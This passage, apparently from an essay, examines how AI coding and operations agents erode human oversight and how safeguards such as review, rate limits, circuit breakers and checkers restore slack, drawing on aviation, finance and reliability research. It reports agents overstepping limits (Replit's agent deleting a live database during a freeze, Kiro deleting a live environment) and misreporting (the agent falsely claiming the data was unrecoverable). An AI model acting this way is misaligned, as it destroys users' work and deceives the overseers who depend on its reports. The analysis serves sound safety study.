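The best-known case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS service was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the service's environment.

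Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer's account had broader permissions than intended, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and the newspaper's sources explain why it did so. An engineer with the same access might have made the same mistake, though few would delete a live service to repair it. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, restoring the kind of approval step that agents tend to remove.

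In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, even though he had told it to change nothing during a freeze. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried a rollback and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

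Both cases look like component failure accidents, because in each an agent took one destructive step with predictable consequences. Neither involved a cascade like those at Microsoft and AWS. The cases support the conclusion that an agent with enough access can cause an outage by itself, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens, since companies rarely publish the causes of small outages. To tell whether agents are more dangerous than engineers, we would need the number of outages per thousand changes made by each, which Amazon's reply did not include.

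## What happens to human supervision when agents do the intermediate work

After the outage involving Kiro, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems. Many organizations also have informal second readers, who read a document only because they need it for their own work.

### Checks that nobody designed

Suppose a furniture maker's buyer wants 1,000 table legs but types 10,000. A clerk turns the request into an order, the warehouse manager finds space for the delivery, and an accountant sets aside the money. None of them is responsible for checking the quantity, but the manager knows that 10,000 legs won't fit, and the accountant may wonder why the bill is ten times last month's. The request also waits overnight in the clerk's tray, so the buyer has until morning to notice the mistake.

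If each of these three people has a 20 percent chance of noticing an error, independently of the others, at least one of them notices 49 percent of the time. Suppose the company also has an official check that catches 70 percent of errors. About 15 percent then get past everybody. If an agent takes over the three jobs and never questions a quantity, 30 percent get through, about twice as many, even though the company has kept all its official safeguards.

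An agent can do better than that, because it could compare every order with the past two years' orders, which no clerk would do. It would match the three people if it noticed 49 percent of the errors. It is at a disadvantage when the relevant fact is not in any record, such as that the loading bay is full of sofas this week. Handoffs between people also have drawbacks, since each one can garble something, and people who count on a later reader may read less carefully.

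People also learn the business by doing these steps. A clerk who has typed a thousand orders knows what a strange one looks like. If agents do the typing, the next supervisor will not have learned to recognize strange orders this way.

### *Ironies of Automation*

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they could not automate. The operator's job is then usually to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

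Operators who monitor an automated plant get less practice at controlling it by hand. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. Skill fades without use, so experts who have spent years watching a screen may overshoot like beginners. If they do, they cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own correction. Yet something is usually wrong when they have to take over, so they need more skill than average then. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

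An operator who has to take over from automation also knows less about what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state, but someone who must step in at once has no time for this. The automation may also have masked a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

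Bainbridge thought that very fast failures needed an automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. For slower failures, she suggested keeping the automation but having operators regularly take manual control or practice on a simulator. The most reliable automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

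### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m. UTC because the airspeed readings no longer agreed.

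The original fault was brief, with a false airspeed showing on the left-hand display for 29 seconds and on the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. But the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed and lost speed. Within a minute it was outside the range in which it could fly normally and was entering a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The plane hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

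All the problems Bainbridge described appear here. The automation handed control to the crew at a difficult moment, at high altitude, in turbulence and at night. Neither copilot had trained in flight to handle the plane manually at high altitude or to deal with false airspeed readings there. One of them had 6,547 flying hours, but cruising on autopilot gives little practice at either. The crew received no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the BEA thinks they probably never understood that they had lost only those readings.

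The captain came back after about a minute and a half, when the plane was already falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning then stopped while the plane was still stalled, because the computers ignored the stall sensors whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling up, which silenced it. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the warning misled people who were trying to understand the problem.

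Automation was only part of the cause. The BEA also criticized the training, the cockpit displays and how the industry had learned from earlier cases of iced probes. The crews in those cases had also failed to apply the correct procedure, but their planes had stayed close to their flight paths, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control.

A handoff on the ground failed too. The Brazilian air traffic controller expected his colleague in Dakar to call if the plane did not appear, while the controller in Dakar was waiting to hear from the next center along the route. About six hours passed between the crew's expected radio call and the first alert. This delayed the search but played no part in the crash. A handoff does not work as a check if each side relies on the other to notice a problem.

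### One supervisor with 20 agents

A company's supervisor has far more time than an airline pilot, but may have to follow many jobs at once. Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 agents, each agent raises two questions an hour, and each question takes 1.2 minutes to answer. That makes 40 questions and 48 minutes of work an hour, so the supervisor is busy 80 percent of the time. By the queue formula given earlier, there are on average 4 questions in the system, including the one being answered, and an agent gets its answer after about 6 minutes.

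The company then adds four agents. The supervisor now has 57.6 minutes of work an hour, a load of 96 percent. The average number of unanswered questions rises from 4 to 24, and the average time to an answer rises from 6 minutes to 30. One more agent would bring the load to 100 percent, and the queue would keep growing.

The formula assumes that agents keep working on other things and raise new questions while they wait. If each agent instead stops until it has its answer, the average rises only from about 2 questions to about 3, because a waiting agent asks nothing new. Stopping protects the supervisor but leaves agents idle, which managers will notice. An agent that proceeds on its best guess keeps the work moving, but the supervisor may not reach its question until the guess has already had consequences.

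The supervisor can also shorten the queue by reading less. If each question takes one minute instead of 1.2, 24 agents produce 48 minutes of work an hour, and the load is back to 80 percent. Saving 12 seconds per question shortens the queue as much as removing four agents, but nobody sees what the supervisor failed to read. Even 1.2 minutes is short compared with the quarter of an hour or more that Bainbridge's operators took to learn the state of one plant.

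Questions also tend to arrive together when something goes wrong. If a shared database fails and all 24 agents ask about it at once, the last answer comes after almost 29 minutes, assuming each question takes no longer than a routine one. A good supervisor would answer them all together, but would first have to recognize the common cause in 24 differently worded questions.

### Agents on call

Software companies keep engineers on call to respond when a service fails, often at night. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents can now do most of this work. An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it could, and call a person only for a really new problem, with the evidence already assembled. He doubts that most teams will adopt this arrangement but thinks they should.

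Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that such agents will solve many incidents but worries about the ones they can't. Tane expects the agents to recognize such an incident and call somebody. In Hochstein's scenario, they first try to repair the system and make it worse, and people join only after several failed attempts. Those people must then work out both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have changed since. They may also have to counteract agents that are still trying to fix the system.

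Hochstein's argument uses Ashby's law, a 1950s principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that a controller must be able to match the variety of the situations it faces. If there are ten kinds of fault and each needs a different repair, a script with four repairs will leave at least six kinds unrepaired. An agent that can write its own commands has far more possible responses, so it can handle many faults that a script can't. But that variety also makes it hard for people to predict what the agent will do or reconstruct what it did. Perrow wanted whoever was nearest to an odd failure to be free to act on it, and under Tane's plan that would be an agent.

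Tane and Hochstein could both be right. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and engineers take an hour to fix each one, for a total of 100 hours of disruption. Agents then fix 95 of them in five minutes each but make the other five worse, so those last ten hours each. Total disruption falls to about 58 hours, but the longest incident lasts ten times as long. An online shop might accept this. A hospital that can work on paper for an hour but not for ten should refuse. The engineers also lose practice. If ten of them share the on-call work equally, each goes from handling ten incidents a year to handling one hard incident every two years.

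Aviation offers some evidence for Hochstein's scenario. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (David Woods, 2025) presents a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In these cases, automated systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to recover or hid another system's fault. Some compensated for a fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Crews could not always tell which system was in charge of what, and control sometimes came back to them late and abruptly. The 18 cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they don't show how often automation causes these problems. Flights on which it prevented trouble presumably far outnumber them.

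Woods, who studies how organizations cope with surprises, reaches a different conclusion from Tane. He treats people and software agents as one team whose work overlaps in time, so a person should be able to see what the agents are about to do. He also wants developers to test how well the whole team handles interruptions. Tane's plan brings the person in only after the agents give up, when joining is hardest.

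### How much review remains in software work

Software companies have given agents more of their intermediate work than most other businesses have. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude now writes about 90 percent of the code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's amended securities filing, reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had earlier put it at eightfold compared with 2021 to 2025.

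With 45 times as much code, people can't review everything as carefully as they used to. If a colleague needed half an hour a day to review one engineer's code in 2024, the same care would now take more than 22 hours a day. Some of the new code may be routine and need less attention, but reviewers must still either read most of it faster or have a machine read it.

People still make many of the decisions. Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, people usually decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. Sessions also succeeded more often when the person knew the subject well. This is encouraging for supervision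 today, but it leaves open Bainbridge's question of where the next generation will get that knowledge.

Google's account suggests closer human involvement. AI generates 75 percent of its new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. AI's share was 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by fall 2025. Neither company's numbers measure how carefully people read what they approve.

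At some software firms, human review has become the slowest step. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software the firms shipped. Requests for review nearly doubled and reviews took 49 percent longer, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*. The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

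This bottleneck is also a buffer, because code does no harm to customers while it waits for review. But companies see it mainly as a delay. John Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that at Assembled, the software company he co-founded, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers started using coding agents. The company then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and Wang calls the early results very promising.

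### How shortcuts become normal

Letting software approve low-risk changes may be sensible, but people can gradually count more changes as low-risk because nothing bad has happened so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

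Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. They point to competitive pressure, confidence based on past success, safety information that stays within one department, and weak outside oversight. They also read Three Mile Island as a case of this drift, in which the accident followed years of informal workarounds. Their reading adds to Perrow's by explaining why people had stopped reacting to small faults before the faults combined.

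Approving requests unread for a while without an accident is weaker evidence that the habit is safe than it seems. Suppose that approving an agent's request unread leads to a serious accident once in 10,000 times. The supervisor of 24 agents answers 48 requests an hour, or 384 in an eight-hour day. If the supervisor stops reading them, the chance of avoiding an accident is 96 percent for the first day and 83 percent for the first five-day week. It is a little under half for a month of 20 working days and practically zero for a year. The habit may be well established by the time an accident happens. Agents also make an accident likely sooner, since a person who handled ten requests a day would need almost four years to approve 10,000.

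Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is an analogy and that "consistency is not proof." They chose cases that investigators had documented unusually well, and all of them ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often drift ends that way. A company that relaxes a rule may have learned that the rule was useless. They suggest checking what prompted the change. Rules should change after new safety information if the company is learning, and after a competitor's move if it is drifting. The same test would work for an automated reviewer. A company that lets the reviewer approve a wider range of changes is learning if it first counted the faults in those changes, and drifting if it did so because the queue was too long.

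### Agents as reviewers

Human review often wasn't good to begin with, though much of the above assumes it was. An engineer may skim a change when tired or approve it as a favor to a colleague. An agent can read every line of every change at any hour. Bainbridge herself concluded that people could not do the basic monitoring for rare faults, and that automatic alarms had to do it.

The best evidence for agents comes from Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Some very good engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer would have added to what human review caught.

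This does not mean the reviewer could replace the engineers. Suppose engineers catch 80 of 100 bugs and miss 20. A reviewer that finds a third of the missed ones leaves about 13. Without the engineers, it would also have to catch at least 74 of the 80 bugs they had found, or it would let more bugs through than they did. Past incidents can't show how many of those 80 it would catch, because bugs that people caught never caused an incident. If the reviewer is the same model that wrote the code, it may also share the writer's mistakes, as happened in the experiments where models judged one another's answers.

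Keeping both reviewers is safer, provided people read as carefully as before. The evidence on how well people and AI work together is mixed. In research that Woods describes, AI support helped or did harm depending on the difficulty of the problem, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint result. In the household robot experiment described earlier, explanations did help, perhaps because they were usually right and the faults were simple. An engineer who knows an agent has already read a change may well read it faster. If engineers then catch only 70 of the 100 bugs and the agent finds a third of the remaining 30, 20 bugs get through, as many as before the company had the agent.

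## Ways to restore slack and what they cost

An automated reviewer adds little protection if engineers respond by reading less carefully. Other safeguards also have side effects, and most take time or money every day for protection that a company rarely needs. The table compares seven common measures.

| Measure | Trigger | What it interrupts | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A price, error rate or other measure crosses a threshold | All activity of one kind | Loosens coupling, adds complexity |
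| Limit on rate or size | An action is too large, or there are too many | Only the excess | Loosens coupling, adds little complexity |
| Staged release | Any change to the software | The spread of the change to more users | Loosens coupling, adds complexity while two versions run |
| Compartments | None (permanent) | Paths between groups of machines or agents | Loosens coupling, reduces complexity |
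| Retry limit | Repeated failures | Further attempts | Loosens coupling, adds little complexity |
| Checking step | Each message or action | Messages or actions that break a rule | Loosens coupling, adds complexity |
| Different models and suppliers | None (permanent) | Failures that start in a shared part | Fewer common-mode failures, more complexity |

### Limits and circuit breakers

Limiting the rate and size of an agent's actions caps the damage it can do before somebody responds. If an agent may make 10 payments an hour of up to $500 each, it can lose at most $40,000 in an eight-hour shift. But 50 such agents can lose $2 million in the same shift, so the company also needs a limit on the total. That limit must be able to stop the payments, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which could not stop its orders.

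Limits also block unusual actions that are correct. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent that can never order more than a week's usual supplies can't stock up for an epidemic.

A circuit breaker stops everything, so its false alarms are more disruptive. Suppose a company's agents spend $10,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000, and the amounts follow a bell curve. A breaker set at $14,000 will trip on about six ordinary working days a year. At $16,000 it will trip about once in three years, but a $5,000 error on an average day won't trip it. With the lower setting, staff may get used to restarting the agents without looking for a cause.

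A breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Many programs use one to stop calling a service when too many requests fail. If a database runs on ten machines and one breaks, about 10 percent of requests fail, and a breaker set to trip at 5 percent then cuts users off from the nine machines that still work. Restarting is also risky, because all the callers may return at the same time. Software breakers therefore often let a few test requests through first, just as the five-second pause of 2010 ended with an auction.

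### A worked example of staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few users first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service with a million users releases a new version to 1 percent of them on the first day, 10 percent on the second, 50 percent on the third and everyone on the fourth. If the new version crashes immediately and the company stops the release that day, 10,000 users lose service instead of a million.

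The first stage is much less likely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, the chance that it affects anyone in the first group is only about 10 percent.

A defect that depends on total load can be almost invisible at first. Suppose the new version makes twice as many calls to a shared database, which was running at 60 percent of its capacity. On the first day the load rises to 60.6 percent, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. It reaches 66 percent on the second day and 90 percent on the third. On the fourth day the load would be 120 percent of capacity, and the service fails for everyone. Engineers could have found the defect on the first day by measuring how many calls each request makes, or by sending extra traffic to the updated machines.

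A defect that takes three months to appear, like the one in Microsoft's July 2026 fix, reaches every user long before anyone knows about it. To catch such a defect in the first stage, a company would have to wait three months before updating the other 99 percent of users, which is too long for an urgent security patch. It could instead leave some machines on the old version for a few months, ready to take over. But attackers could still exploit the old flaw on those machines, and the company would need enough of them to carry the load.

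While a release is under way, two versions run side by side and may interpret the same data differently, as Knight Capital's servers did.

### Compartments and retry limits

Compartments eliminate many possible interactions. A hundred agents that can all reach one another form 4,950 pairs. If the company divides them into ten groups of ten, with one link between each pair of groups, there are 450 pairs within groups and 45 links between groups, for a total of 495 connections, a tenth as many.

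The drawback is that compartments can't share their reserves. Suppose demand in each of ten equal compartments varies independently, and each keeps enough spare capacity to cover three standard deviations. Together they need √10, or about 3.2, times as much spare capacity as a single pool that covers three standard deviations of total demand. Operators may therefore be tempted to let one compartment take over another's work, but this reconnects them, as failover did with Microsoft's two gateways. Even unconnected compartments can fail together if they run the same software and the same conditions trigger a defect in it.

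Retry limits reduce the extra load that callers put on a struggling service. They work better when they cap retries at a share of new requests, such as 10 percent, than when they cap the attempts per request. In the earlier three-layer example, a limit of four attempts per request still allowed 64 attempts, while a 10 percent cap at each layer would multiply the load by at most 1.1³, or about 1.33. The server in the earlier example of lasting overload received 700 new requests a second and could process 1,000. With the 10 percent cap, it would get at most 770 attempts a second after the fault and would clear its backlog.

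This cap causes more requests to fail during a fault that retries could have overcome. If 30 percent of attempts fail at random, three retries leave less than 1 percent of requests unanswered. With the cap, only a third of the failed requests get a second attempt, and about 23 percent go unanswered.

### Checks between agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had existed but become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

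The report suggests structured handoffs, in which agents exchange information in a fixed format instead of free text. If the format had required a count of the rows in the file, the count would have been zero. A fixed format reduces complexity by allowing fewer kinds of message, but it also leaves out anything its designers did not provide for. The report also suggests saving checkpoints, so that a long task can return to a state before the mistake.

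A checker can also stand between an agent and the system it acts on. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes one built for agents that manage cloud computers. The agent submits a request with its reasons, and an ordinary program compares the request with a set of rules and the actual state of the system. In the paper's tests, the rules blocked 93 percent of unsafe requests, and a check for consistency with the agent's reasons and its view of the situation caught the rest. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, which gives people almost no extra time to think, so the protection comes from blocking bad actions.

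He and Yu's guarantees assume that every action passes through the checker and that the checker has all the information it needs. The second assumption is hard to meet in a normal accident, because people write rules only for dangers they have thought of. A language model might notice a danger that no rule covers, and central checking reduced factual errors in the experiments described earlier. But Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that confirmation is weaker evidence when the agents are effectively the same agent under different labels.

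The checker can also fail. If it works 99.9 percent of the time, it is down for about nine hours a year. The company must decide in advance whether the agents stop or continue unchecked during an outage. Payments can usually wait a few hours, but warnings about a patient's condition can't.

### Different models and suppliers

A second supplier helps to the extent that its faults differ from the first one's. If two suppliers fail independently and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time, both will be unavailable at the same time for less than an hour a year, compared with almost 88 hours for one alone. This assumes that either can carry the whole load. The estimate also covers only outages, not wrong answers, which different models often share.

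With two suppliers, the company has to test every change with both and train staff to deal with two sets of faults. Each supplier's product also gets less use, so its rarer defects take longer to appear.

### The halts of August 24, 2015

Perrow warned that safeguards can interact with everything already in a system. Events in the US stock market tested this warning on August 24, 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening after losses abroad.

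In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the circuit breakers introduced after the 2010 crash with a more elaborate rule, limit up-limit down. The rule sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent either way for large companies, and forbids trades outside it. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel the orders at that price. Otherwise trading in the share stops everywhere for at least five minutes, then reopens with an auction.

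In the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but hold a basket of other assets. A dealer estimates a fund's value from the prices of the shares it holds, and trades those shares to limit the risk of holding the fund. That morning, many of the shares had no current price. The NYSE opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:40, ten minutes into trading, it had opened only 54 percent of them. The new rule had halted others. Dealers who could not price a fund or limit their risk bought less of it, which made its price more likely to fall and trigger further halts.

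Over 60 percent of the halts happened when prices were rising. The bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, so prices could fall in larger steps than they could later rise, a pattern one dealer described as "elevator down" and "stairs up." A fund that fell from $100 to $80 with 10 percent bands would halt twice, at $90 and $81. If it then climbed back to $100 with 5 percent bands, it would halt four times, at $84, $88.20, $92.61 and $97.24, and those halts would last at least 20 minutes in total. This example assumes that each auction reopens the fund at the limit it had just reached.

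Other safeguards also kept buyers away. According to Wilson and colleagues, some dealers reached the risk limits that an SEC rule requires and could not offer to buy more until someone manually overrode them. Some trading programs probably shut down because they treated the extreme prices as bad data. Dealers also worried that exchanges would cancel their trades, or that a market-wide circuit breaker would leave them with shares they could not sell.

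The market-wide breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent. It did not trip, although SPY, a fund that tracks the index, fell 7.8 percent. According to the SEC staff's analysis, excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the official index used Friday's closing prices for NYSE-listed shares that had not yet opened there, so it fell only 5.2 percent. The cautious opening procedure probably kept the breaker from tripping, though nobody knows whether a 15-minute halt would have helped.

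The halts were not the original cause of the trouble. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the halts followed a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts. Late openings can't explain everything either, because all Nasdaq shares opened on time and a large fund that held only Nasdaq shares still fell much further than the shares did. But the SEC found that safeguards made the day worse. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of the funds, allowed only a narrow range of prices, which slowed the rebound and may have caused more halts.

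### How the exchanges repaired the rule

Many of the halts seem to have come from bad starting prices. If a share opened without a trade, the rule centered its first band on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which could be far from any sensible value. Since July 2016, the rule has used the previous day's closing price instead. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* reports about 75 percent fewer unnecessary halts after the change.

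Two more changes took effect in November 2017. Until then, other exchanges could resume trading a share ten minutes after a halt began, even if its main exchange had not reopened it. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) required them to wait for the main exchange's auction, which brings buyers and sellers together in one place, unless the main exchange had a technical fault. The main exchanges also agreed to extend an auction when necessary and to widen its price range with each extension.

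The double-width bands at the opening were harder to fix. Wilson and colleagues suggested special bands that would let a share's price recover after a fall, but warned that these would add complexity and might confuse traders. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) approved the simpler solution of no longer doubling the bands at the opening. The exchanges' own data suggested that this could triple or quadruple the number of times prices hit a limit or trading stopped, though the exchanges expected traders to adjust. Narrow bands can also stop prices from reflecting news, but the SEC accepted the risk of more frequent limits and halts because wide bands let through trades at badly wrong prices.

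The evidence suggests that the rule does more good than harm. SEC economists found signs that it reduced brief, extreme price moves more than the earlier breakers had, though the result depended on their method. Another analysis found more halts and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares, but it covered the period before the 2016 repair. In 2025 prices hit a limit 97,195 times, and only 11 percent of these led to a halt, or about 43 halts a day, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). August 24 supports Perrow's warning that safeguards interact in unforeseen ways, but the exchanges corrected the worst of these interactions without giving up the protection.

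The exchanges now want to protect overnight trading too. Their proposal, published in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), would generally forbid trades more than 20 percent outside the range set by two prices from earlier in the day. They chose one percentage for almost all shares partly because traders would understand it more easily. If an exchange halted a share, the share would stay halted for the rest of the night. The exchanges concede that these limits may keep some prices from reflecting news, and plan to use data from this first phase to design a permanent rule.

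### Who pays for slack

The company that runs a system pays for its buffers but shares the benefit with its customers and their customers. Suppose spare servers cost a company $1 million a year and reduce expected outage losses by $3 million, of which $600,000 would have fallen on the company. Buying the servers would produce a net gain of $2 million overall but leave the company $400,000 worse off, so it has a reason not to buy them.

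Customers could pay extra for reliability, but they cannot easily tell how much slack they are getting. A service with 40 percent spare capacity looks the same as one with 10 percent until demand surges. Contracts often promise to refund part of the monthly fee after an outage, but that may be tiny compared with what the customer lost. Suppliers may not know who depends on them, as with the German hotel's chlorine warnings.

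Companies can also protect themselves in ways that harm others. When trading firms' programs paused in May 2010, each firm avoided losses, but the market lost buyers.

A company may have too little slack because it misjudges the risk, not only because others share the benefits. Knight Capital seems to have done so. It bore most of the loss from its own error, so it already had good reason to install a limit that worked, and charging it for other people's losses might not have changed its judgment. Slack can also cost more than the losses it prevents. If the spare servers in the example cost $4 million, even a company that bore every loss should do without them.

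### What regulators require

Financial regulators require some slack. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010, the US rule behind the dealers' risk limits, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes.

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, cover several of the measures in the table. A trading firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Before it deploys a new algorithm, it must limit how many instruments and venues the algorithm can trade on and how large its orders can be, which is a form of staged release. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. If many algorithms stop at once, that employee could become a bottleneck, as the people who had to override risk limits in August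 2015 may have been. Exchanges must be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price move.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to maintain backup systems, test them and report major incidents. Before a firm hands an important function to a technology provider, it must consider whether it would depend too heavily on that provider, and it must have a plan for leaving. European supervisors also directly oversee the providers they designate as critical, which helps because customers can't see how much slack a supplier has. However, the law requires "adequate" spare capacity without specifying an amount, and many firms could plan to move to the same alternative provider.

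British rules instead require banks to set the longest disruption that each important service could undergo without intolerable harm. Since March 2025, banks have also had to be able to restore each service within that time, but they can choose how.

None of these rules was written specifically for AI agents, but they apply when a firm uses agents for work the rules cover. Guidance on how agents interact is newer and not binding. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) identifies six ways that several agents in a single environment could fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which followed in August 2026, extends the analysis to agents that belong to different organizations and examines who can act when something goes wrong.

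If one organization runs all the agents, it can inspect or stop any of them. If several organizations share an environment, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a common agreement, like the framework that lets an airline fly from Sydney to Singapore under two national regulators. The members would share monitoring data, and a circuit breaker would stop the agents if, for example, their prices began to move together suspiciously. The breaker must be automatic if the agents act faster than people can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. It adds that quirks that are harmless in single agents might add up to harmful results across many.

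A stock exchange can pause all trading in a share, but nobody has the authority to pause everyone's agents on the open internet. An organization can restrict what its own agent may do, which makes the agent safer but less useful. It can also have its agent deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards, but there are still few ways to check an unknown agent's identity and record.

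## Whether complexity and coupling predict accidents

Slack is worth adding if complexity and tight coupling lead to accidents. Perrow drew this conclusion mostly from studying accidents. Case studies like his can explain an accident, but they leave out similar systems that ran for years without one. Other researchers looked for such systems.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They called these high reliability organizations because they ran hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not.

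Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that an aircraft carrier's flight operations are too complex for anyone to know every task involved. The ship's formal hierarchy is steep, but the crew's flexibility surprised the researchers. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, according to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). The crew thus combines central command with local authority, which Perrow doubted any organization could do.

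*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes the practices that researchers credit for these good records. High reliability organizations study every known failure and near miss, and treat a long run without trouble as a reason to look harder for problems. They employ people with varied training so that someone will question the obvious explanation. A small group always keeps track of the whole operation. Teams practice responding to surprises, and anyone can raise an alarm and stop work.

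Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers chose organizations for their good safety records. If organizations with many accidents also rehearse surprises and study near misses, those practices can't explain the good records. The organizations studied also had advantages that few companies share. They understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly, and in peacetime an aircraft carrier can postpone flights in bad weather with little consequence. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the same research, concedes that the original studies covered only parts of larger organizations, which may not represent the whole.

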